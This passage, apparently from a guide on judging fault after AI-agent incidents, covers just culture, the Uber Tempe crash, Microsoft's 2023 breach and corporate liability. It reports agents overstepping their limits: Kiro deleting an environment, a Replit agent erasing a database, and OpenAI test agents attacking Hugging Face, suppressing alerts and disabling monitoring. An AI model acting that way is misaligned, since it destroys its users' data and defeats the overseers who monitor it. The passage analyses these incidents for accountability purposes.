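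The list of repairs does name people, because each repair needs an owner. It also needs a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state, so "improve monitoring" is too vague. One person owns the whole document, and senior engineers check whether the analysis goes deep enough. Google advises companies to reward staff for completing repairs as well as for writing reports. If a similar incident happens again, the team should ask whether the earlier repairs took too long or addressed the wrong problem.

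In Google's own case study, automation was retiring one rack of servers. When engineers retried a failed step, the software treated an empty list as "no filter" and erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide within minutes. Google says the repairs it made afterwards dramatically reduced the scale of a similar failure three years later.

A blameless review does not clear anyone of fault, because reviewers start by assuming that everyone involved, even a saboteur, meant well and acted correctly on the information they had.

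Managers also take a risk when they search a blameless review for disciplinary evidence. Sidney Dekker's *Just culture* (2008) describes a pipeline explosion that killed three people in Washington State in 1999. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry while safety investigators were still working, and several employees then refused to answer questions from either. Reason recommends keeping the department that collects reports separate from the one that disciplines staff. Anyone assessing fault should therefore gather evidence separately from the review and tell people what the interviews are for.

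### Whether just culture works

There is little evidence that just culture increases reporting, and even less that it makes organisations safer. Much of the evidence comes from aviation and hospitals, and none of the studies below involved AI agents.

British Airways promised its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident. Reason writes that the number of reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the airline's top two risk categories fell by two thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. There was no comparison airline, so other changes could explain both trends. Dekker cites a 50% drop in incident reports after Dutch air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss, which also suggests that the threat of punishment discourages reporting.

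Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, tested a training programme for 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after it. On a three-point scale, nurses' average rating of how often they reported errors rose from 1.45 to 2.30. The change is large, but the nurses were describing their own behaviour and the study had no control group. The published breakdown of the head nurses' knowledge also covers only 50 of the 70.

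*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies from 2021 onwards. Supportive and non-punitive responses were generally associated with less distress among staff after an incident. Most of the studies relied on staff self-reports collected at a single point in time, so they cannot show that the responses reduced the distress. None prospectively evaluated whether such responses led people to report more incidents or near misses.

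*An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) reports the least encouraging result. Of 270 American hospitals that answered a survey, 211 had adopted just culture, but adoption was not associated with hospital quality ratings. More than half of the hospitals believed it had helped, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. Hospitals meant different things by the term, so the study may show only that adopting the label makes little difference.

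Even successful reporting doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. Reason describes a Swedish workplace study in which a reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvement but no significant fall in accidents. After staff learned to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe but no less frequent. Google says its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but publishes no figures.

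This evidence modestly supports protecting people who report honest errors, but it does not justify telling a board that a just culture policy will prevent another deletion.

### "User error" at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Standard's summary of a February 2026 *Financial Times* report, which relied on people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

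Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. The company has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

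"User error" partly explains the failure. The agent could delete the environment because people had given it enough access, so Amazon was right to repair the permissions first. But the term covers wrong clicks, misunderstandings and deliberate shortcuts, and it doesn't identify the user. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have been the person who misconfigured the role.

Amazon's argument that the problem could have happened with any tool also weakens the case for blaming the user. If another engineer could easily have caused the same interruption, the engineer involved may well pass the substitution test. The new peer review applies to everyone, which suggests that Amazon saw a weakness in its process as well as one person's mistake.

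The accounts of the approval rules are hard to reconcile. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally required. If so, an engineer making the change by hand might have faced a check that the AI tool did not, and the phrase "any developer tool or manual action" would be misleading. But if Amazon made peer review mandatory only afterwards, perhaps nobody faced such a check. Deciding between these readings would require knowing which approval rules were in force that December.

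Amazon also told reporters that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The misconfigured role explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. A person with the same access might have picked a less drastic repair. An unnamed source quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". An assessor would need a warning from before the incident, and the name of whoever received it, to use that against anyone.

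### Who draws the line

Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University's aviation school, thinks people who use schemes like Reason's start from the wrong question. They look for the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct as if it already existed. "Culpability does not inhere in the act," he writes. He argues that people decide afterwards whether an act was culpable, so the question that matters is who has the power to decide.

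He applies this to the tree itself. Someone has to prove what a person intended, and someone decides which expertise counts as proof. Workers constantly adapt written rules to real conditions, so calling an adaptation a "violation" assumes the rule was right. Training that looks deficient to one observer may look normal for the industry to another.

Dekker describes a British surgeon in New Zealand who was charged with manslaughter after three patients died. The deaths could also have been evidence of poor checks on doctors arriving from abroad, or of poor staffing at the hospital, which gave him medical students as assistants instead of regular junior staff. Prosecutors had no reason to pursue those explanations. A company has a similar problem if it asks the payroll engineer's manager to judge the engineer, because the manager set the deadline.

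Reason replies that organisations have to draw a line somewhere. A blanket amnesty "would lack credibility in the eyes of the workforce", since people usually know which colleagues habitually bend the rules and lose faith when those colleagues face no consequences. His argument is convincing in extreme cases. It would be strange to tell the dental clinics that the saboteur's guilt depended on who described the act. Dekker has the better argument in the middle of the decision tree, where the answer depends on words such as "workable" and "comparable". He accepts that organisations must make such judgments, but wants them to decide in advance who will make them and to involve people who know the work.

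The American scheme for reporting aviation incidents, as Reason describes it, answers both concerns reasonably well. NASA collects the reports but has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator publishes the conditions for waiving a penalty: the breach must be inadvertent and involve no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the pilot must report it within ten days and have had no other violation in the previous five years. Pilots can therefore work out whether they qualify before they report. However, because accidents are excluded, the penalty can still depend partly on the outcome of the breach.

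The payroll company could copy much of this. It could publish its rules before the next incident and appoint a panel that includes engineers from other teams. Neither the manager who set the deadline nor the head of security, whose three-day queue is part of the case, should sit on the panel. The members should judge the engineer's decision before they learn how many records the company lost. If they conclude that she had no workable alternative, they should put the same questions to the people who left her without one.

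## Judging the organisation

Only managers can fix a three-day queue for approvals or a workload of 400 requests a day. An assessor who finds such problems has to judge the managers too, and decide whether the failure was a single lapse or organisational neglect. A lapse happens within arrangements that usually work, whereas neglect means that nobody was properly looking after the risk. An assessor can tell them apart by imagining that someone careful had taken over the engineer's job a month before the incident. If that person would probably have prevented the failure, it was more likely a lapse. If they would have inherited the same unanswered warnings and missing safeguard, the organisation is mostly at fault.

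### The signs of neglect

Six signs suggest neglect, but all of them can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Evidence to ask for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated warnings without action | Dated warnings about the same risk, who read them, and what the readers did next | Someone investigated and had a good reason to do nothing, or hundreds of similar warnings had been false alarms |
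| No named owner | The risk register, job descriptions, tickets that teams passed back and forth | Somebody was dealing with the risk in practice and had the authority to do so |
| Basic controls missing | The settings in force, compared with the company's own policy and with similar companies | Another control covered the same risk |
| Exceptions that became routine | The number of waivers, their expiry dates, how many requests managers refused | Someone reviewed each waiver and ended some of them |
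| Rewards for speed over checking | Bonus criteria, promotions, what happened to people who delayed a launch | Staff had stopped work over safety concerns and suffered no penalty |
| Agreed repairs never finished | The repair list, with owners, budgets and dates | Temporary protection was in place, or managers had recorded why other repairs were more urgent |

Any large organisation has some unread warnings and overdue repairs, so the assessor needs to know how common they were. Suppose the security team at the dental-software company filed 60 reports in the year before the deletion. If other teams closed 57 of them within a month, and the report on over-broad credentials got lost in a reorganisation, the company had a working system for handling reports, with a gap in it. If instead 41 were still open, and managers saw that figure every month, the company had largely stopped dealing with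 security reports.

The signs also overlap. A risk without an owner will usually have an unfinished repair too, because nobody was responsible for finishing it. The assessor should therefore not count the two as independent evidence.

The controls that count as basic change over time. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to an article from INFORMS (2026), a society for operations research, "Replit" then became shorthand among engineers for a set of requirements: isolated test environments, minimal permissions for tools, explicit approval of destructive operations, and records good enough to reconstruct a failure. A company that had none of these controls in 2026 can hardly argue that they were obscure.

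### Latent conditions and gradual drift

James Reason, whose decision tree grades individual acts, also explained how organisations make people more likely to fail. He distinguished active failures, the errors of people in direct contact with a system, from latent conditions, which managers and designers create earlier and which may do no harm for years. Over-broad credentials and approval queues that nobody has time to read are both latent conditions. In his "Swiss cheese" model, each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

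James Reason thought that every organisation has latent conditions and that they need not come from bad decisions. Investigators who look for them after an accident will therefore always find some. A latent condition helps explain the accident, but it is evidence of neglect only if someone knew or should have known about it and had a reasonable chance to fix it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people stop seeing such conditions as dangerous. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. After each safe return, engineers and managers analysed the damage and accepted it as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a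 safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the breach becomes the new norm.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent completes 200 independent jobs without a serious error, its true error rate could still be about 1.5% per job, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n when there are no failures in n trials. If a company then dropped human approval and ran 2,000 more jobs, that rate would produce 30 serious errors on average.

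In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to agents. He describes people gradually coming to rely too much on the output of language models, which he considers unreliable and untrusted components. In his commentary on the essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) writes that he had long worried nobody would care about hostile instructions planted in an agent's input until an attack caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

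The idea is harder to apply to agents. NASA had a written design standard, so Vaughan could show when people departed from it. In AI, as *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) points out, companies develop safety standards alongside deployment and have no stock of operating experience to base them on. The assessor can instead compare the company's current rules with its earlier ones. If the company first required approval for every deletion, then only for deletions above 100 records, then above 10,000, the assessor can measure the drift. The company may have had good reasons for each change, such as better backups, so the assessor should look for a reason recorded at the time.

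The paper contrasts this drift with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break a safety norm because they expect to gain more than they lose. The difference affects the grade of fault. A calculating manager who understood that the risk was substantial and unjustified was reckless. Managers who had drifted may have thought the practice was safe, which suggests negligence at most. Vaughan's theory doesn't excuse anyone, though, since a reasonable organisation would check whether its standards had slipped.

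### Whether some accidents are nobody's fault

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are "normal" because even excellent management cannot prevent every disaster in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling, where one failure quickly triggers the next. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, applies this idea to the attack on Hugging Face. It compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread out of control in 1988 and infected about a tenth of the internet. On this view, society should treat such accidents as inevitable and learn from them.

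Perrow's argument is a useful reason not to infer neglect from the accident alone. It fits OpenAI's case only partly, because about six weeks passed between the first staff observation and the break-in, which gave OpenAI's teams time to compare their warnings. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS, by contrast, was tightly coupled. Perrow also meant his argument as a reason to redesign or abandon some technologies. If accidents are unavoidable in a system, whoever decided to run it should be able to explain why the benefits justified them.

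### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

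The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments. Each time it changed the label, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it was too late, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

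Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because of possible radar interference with its own system. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

That left the driver as the last safeguard. Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

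Several of the six signs support that verdict. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It had given the safety duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining person had to watch the road and log unusual events on a tablet. Cruise, a competitor, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

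Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still found 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore enforced the rule when it caught someone, but it also knew that drivers were using their phones, which makes the lack of routine checks harder to defend. It also knew that people might cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its drivers to expect this, yet its software could not account for it.

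Five days before the crash, Uber operations manager Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some drivers did not seem properly trained, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, Leftlane News reported in *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also complained that the company had not promptly investigated several earlier accidents, according to Smart Cities Dive.

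Five days is too short to prove that executives neglected the email. A fleet-wide change of crew might reasonably take longer, though the executives could have paused the tests. The email is better evidence of what had been happening for months, and of what the executives would have learned if they had asked.

Evidence that Uber rewarded speed over checking is weaker. Vasquez received a performance award in late 2017, but its criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Uber's decision to run more cars with fewer people in each suggests pressure to test faster, but no published document shows that anyone weighed the risk to safety.

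Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber had dropped the second person partly because everything was going so well, and called this automation complacency too. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had done so 73 times. If every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the cars had driven roughly 560,000 miles. Even without a death, that record proved little about safety, because it could not rule out a rate as high as one death per 187,000 miles, more than 400 times the rate for ordinary American driving. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate.

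The changes Uber made after the crash confirm that the precautions were feasible. It put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away for several seconds, alert the operator in the car and send a report to a supervisor. It also set up an independent safety department.

### Who answered for the crash

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from Arizona State University's law journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an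 autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The lawyers argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her without a colleague.

Nobody charged the company. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. The county attorney there, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain the decision further.

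That letter addresses only criminal liability, and it came eight months before the NTSB published its conclusions, so an assessor should not treat it as a finding that Uber had been careful. Arizona's main route to convicting a company of a felony requires that directors or a senior manager took part in, authorised or recklessly tolerated the criminal conduct. Poor oversight spread over many people may not meet that test.

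Vasquez was at fault because she knew the phone rule and broke it for most of a trip. But her employer had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had then removed the colleague and the checks that might have kept her attentive. Even if each legal decision was correct, it seems unjust that she alone received a criminal conviction.

### Microsoft's forgotten key

A neglected credential made the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online possible, as at PocketOS, though no AI agent took part. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had obtained a signing key, created by Microsoft in 2016, that lets its holder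 forge the tokens that prove a user's identity.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand until that year, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. It had automated key replacement in its business systems and intended to do the same for consumer keys, but hadn't by the time of the intrusion. It also had no alert for old keys. A separate flaw let the consumer key open business accounts.

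It is reasonable to pause a process for a few weeks after it causes an outage. But two years later, Microsoft had not finished the agreed repair, and this exception had become its normal way of managing keys.

The board gave seven grounds for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors, including those with the key.
2. It did not detect the theft. The State Department did, using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence.
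3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 Microsoft let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network.
5. It was slow to correct a false public statement. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of this account, and admitted the inaccuracy to the board in November, but did not correct the post until March 2024.
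6. Hackers whom the US government has linked to Russian intelligence broke into Microsoft's corporate email in a separate incident, disclosed in January 2024.
7. So many essential services depend on Microsoft's products that it must meet the highest standards.

The board acknowledged that "any one of the failings described above might be understandable", but it inferred a failure of governance and culture from their combination.

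That method is sound if the failings point to a common cause, but the seven grounds are not equally strong. The seventh sets the standard Microsoft had to meet, so it is not evidence of whether Microsoft met it. The sixth is weak because the board had not investigated the second intrusion, and the compromised laptop could have been an ordinary lapse. The comparison with other providers is much stronger. Google, for instance, had redesigned its identity systems after hackers attacked it in 2009, so the precautions were available and the threat was well known.

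The uncorrected statement is probably the best evidence about Microsoft's culture, because people there chose for months not to correct it. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed the explanation would think Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. To show neglect more directly, an assessor would want the budget requests for the automatic key system and the names of the people who postponed it.

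Security expert Adam Shostack called the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft a "well-earned rebuke" and thought the board had given the company the benefit of the doubt (*CSRB Report on Microsoft*, Shostack + Friends Blog).

Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After the board's report, it expanded the programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credits the company with significant effort to improve its foundations in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, written days after the report came out. Tying pay to security addresses the sign about rewards, but judging whether it changed anyone's decisions requires later evidence, such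 as how many promised repairs Microsoft finished on time.

The board did not get to look for that evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board had not finished reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

### When a fault belongs to the company

A company acts only through people, so the law needs rules about whose conduct counts as the company's. English courts traditionally looked for a senior individual, the "directing mind", who was personally guilty. That test worked for small firms but let large ones escape liability. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, an official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The manslaughter prosecution of the company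 still collapsed because prosecutors could not prove that any one senior person was guilty.

Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation's guilt no longer depends on the guilt of particular individuals, according to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*. The Act's opening provision, *Corporate manslaughter and corporate homicide*, makes an organisation guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care to the person who died. The way senior management managed or organised those activities must be a substantial element of the breach. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation.

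The Act also lets jurors consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged a safety breach or led people to tolerate it, which is close to Vaughan's idea.

If the Tempe crash had happened in Britain, a jury would at least have had a case to consider. Uber cut the crew across its whole fleet, which looks like a decision for senior management, and it had no safety plan to weigh against that decision. Jurors would still have had to decide whether Uber's conduct fell *far* below the standard, given that one attentive driver could have prevented the death.

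The Act covers only deaths, so it would not apply to an agent that deletes data. The penalty is a fine, according to CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. HSE's *About corporate manslaughter*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that prosecutors use the Act against the organisation, not individuals. Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted under the Act in February 2011, as vLex's *Corporate Manslaughter* records. It was a small firm run by one director, so the case hardly tested how the Act works against a large organisation.

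In *Caremark* (1996), a court in the US state of Delaware held that company directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to their attention. Later cases established that directors can breach this duty in two ways, by failing completely to set up such a system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information it provides. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

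Two later cases show how demanding the test is. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed three deaths from listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system at all for monitoring food safety, the company's central risk. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but the board had given the subject to committees and the complaint did not show bad faith.

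Ordinary neglect will rarely make directors liable under *Caremark*. The doctrine is mainly useful to an assessor for deciding which documents to request. Board minutes and committee reports show whether directors had a regular way to hear about agent incidents and how they responded. If a company's business depends on agents and its board has never asked for reports on agent incidents, its oversight is poor even if no court would find bad faith.

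### The problem of many hands

Attributing a failure to the system can leave nobody responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996.

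In the Tempe crash, for example, one group at Uber chose how the software would brake, and others switched off Volvo's system, reduced the crew and did not watch the recordings. Each could say, perhaps truthfully, that their choice would have been safe if the other safeguards had worked. The NTSB attributes these choices to Uber's self-driving division as a whole, which is proper because its job is to prevent future crashes. But this means the public can examine only Vasquez's conduct in detail.

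The usual reply is that whoever had the authority to change the system is responsible. An engineer may be unable to hire a second driver, but somebody approved the smaller crew and could have reversed the decision. Thompson adds that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. A jury dividing compensation has to make the shares add up to 100%, but three managers can each be fully to blame for failing to address the same risk.

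But authority alone is too broad a test. A chief executive can change almost anything, so they would be responsible for every failure, and a public resignation could then replace one scapegoat with another. The assessor should also ask whether the person knew or should have known about the risk, and whether they had the time and resources to act. Uber's head of operations was also in charge of safety but lacked the background for it, so part of the responsibility belongs to whoever combined the two jobs. Miller seems to have lacked the authority to restore the second driver, and he did what he could by warning the people who had it.

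A company can reduce the problem in advance by recording who may widen an agent's access, who receives the warnings and who can stop the agent. If no such record exists after an incident, the assessor can start with the person who was responsible for assigning those duties.

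## What courts and regulators do with the finding

An assessor may conclude that an engineer was negligent and that two managers were reckless. How much these findings matter in law depends on the claim, because some remedies vary with the degree of fault and others require none.

### When the grade of fault changes the result

Ordinary compensation hardly depends on the grade of fault. If an agent's deletion costs a dental clinic $20,000, the clinic can claim $20,000 whether the engineer was incompetent, negligent or reckless.

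Punitive damages depend on the finding. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a claimant may recover them on top of compensation by proving "oppression, fraud, or malice" with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice in this section includes "despicable conduct" in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, so it covers serious recklessness as well as intent to harm, but even gross negligence is not enough.

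To win punitive damages from a company, the claimant must also tie the conduct to an officer, a director or a managing agent, meaning someone with real discretion over company policy. Suppose the dental company's engineer knew that the agent had deleted genuine records in a trial and used the broad credential anyway. The clinics could seek punitive damages from him, and also from the company if, for example, a director had read the trial result and told him to go ahead. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the Pinto case, the jury awarded one claimant about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

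A finding of wilful harm can also reduce what the victim recovers. In California, insurers do not have to pay for losses that the insured caused wilfully, though the law lets them cover negligence. Companies there also cannot insure themselves against punitive damages. A claimant suing a small company may therefore recover more by proving negligence than by proving sabotage.

Under Article 83 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, regulators deciding on a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, along with its gravity, any earlier infringements and how the regulator found out. The maximum fine for inadequate security is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a regulator can fine a company only if the infringement was intentional or negligent, but need not show that the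 company's management knew about it. The same month, the court held that the seriousness of the fault does not affect how much compensation a victim receives.

### California's case against OpenAI

The main test of these questions for AI agents began on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

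The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists earlier incidents at RubyGems, a software repository, and at the Wikimedia Foundation. The complaint also alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

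Bonta has used stronger language outside court. In a newsletter on November 22, he wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. "Disregarded" suggests recklessness, whereas the complaint's phrase "ignored or missed" could also describe negligence.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". This could suggest 80 similar attacks, but a loss of control might also mean that an agent ignored an order to stop and harmed nobody. The total is poor evidence of how careful OpenAI was until the company or the state publishes a definition of an incident, a list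 of the incidents and the number of test runs.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. Bonta had served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Unlike the charge against Joseph Sullivan, this accusation is not criminal. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena covers, so an assessor would need the subpoenas' wording, OpenAI's objections and a list of what it withheld.

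OpenAI denies that it has been evasive. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement, but it is risky as a defence on foreseeability, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could have foreseen it too.

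California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties, give up the profits from practices the state calls risky, and restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on the allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

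### Why the state did not need to plead negligence

To win a negligence case, the state would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty and caused it damage. The most obvious victim is Hugging Face, which can sue for itself. But an order won by Hugging Face might protect only Hugging Face, while Bonta wants to change how OpenAI tests its models.

The Unfair Competition Law avoids most of these problems. When the attorney general sues, he must prove that a statement was likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone lost money or that the company meant to deceive. He must still identify the statements and show that they were misleading when OpenAI made them. A promise to monitor every test would be easy to check, unlike one of "robust monitoring", which may be too vague to be false.

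Proving that the testing itself was unfair raises many of the same questions as proving negligence. Under one test, which resembles the Hand formula, California courts weigh the harm from a practice against its usefulness. OpenAI could argue that it has to test dangerous abilities before releasing a model. The state could accept this and ask why the tests lacked monitoring that the company already used elsewhere. AB 316 would probably stop OpenAI from answering that its agents acted autonomously.

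The nuisance claim is less predictable. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That describes a widespread burden, but the state must prove that the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and that it affected a right of the general public, not only the private rights of several organisations. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for homes while knowing the danger. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view of nuisance in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

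OpenAI can also argue that it has changed its safeguards, so a court has nothing left to stop. Boone reports that the complaint mentions an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If similar failures continued after the safeguards changed, the case for a court order is much stronger.

### What counts as one violation

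The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation but does not define a violation. Smalley reports that the state wants the penalty to apply to each defendant separately, and the complaint names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The table shows how the maximum penalty changes with what counts as a violation. The count of 80 comes from the complaint, and the other counts are invented.

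| What the court counts as one violation | Count | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each unauthorised entry to an outside account or server | 4,000 | $10 million | $20 million |
| Each California user who saw a misleading safety claim | 2,000,000 | $5 billion | $10 billion |

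The largest figures come from the deception claim, because one false sentence can reach millions of people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. It struck out about $42 million in penalties for conversations with doctors because the state had not proved what the sales staff said in them.

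A judge can set the penalty well below the maximum and must consider the seriousness and persistence of the misconduct, the defendant's wealth and whether the defendant acted wilfully. The state can therefore establish a violation without proving recklessness, but evidence of recklessness could multiply the penalty.

### Other suits and inquiries

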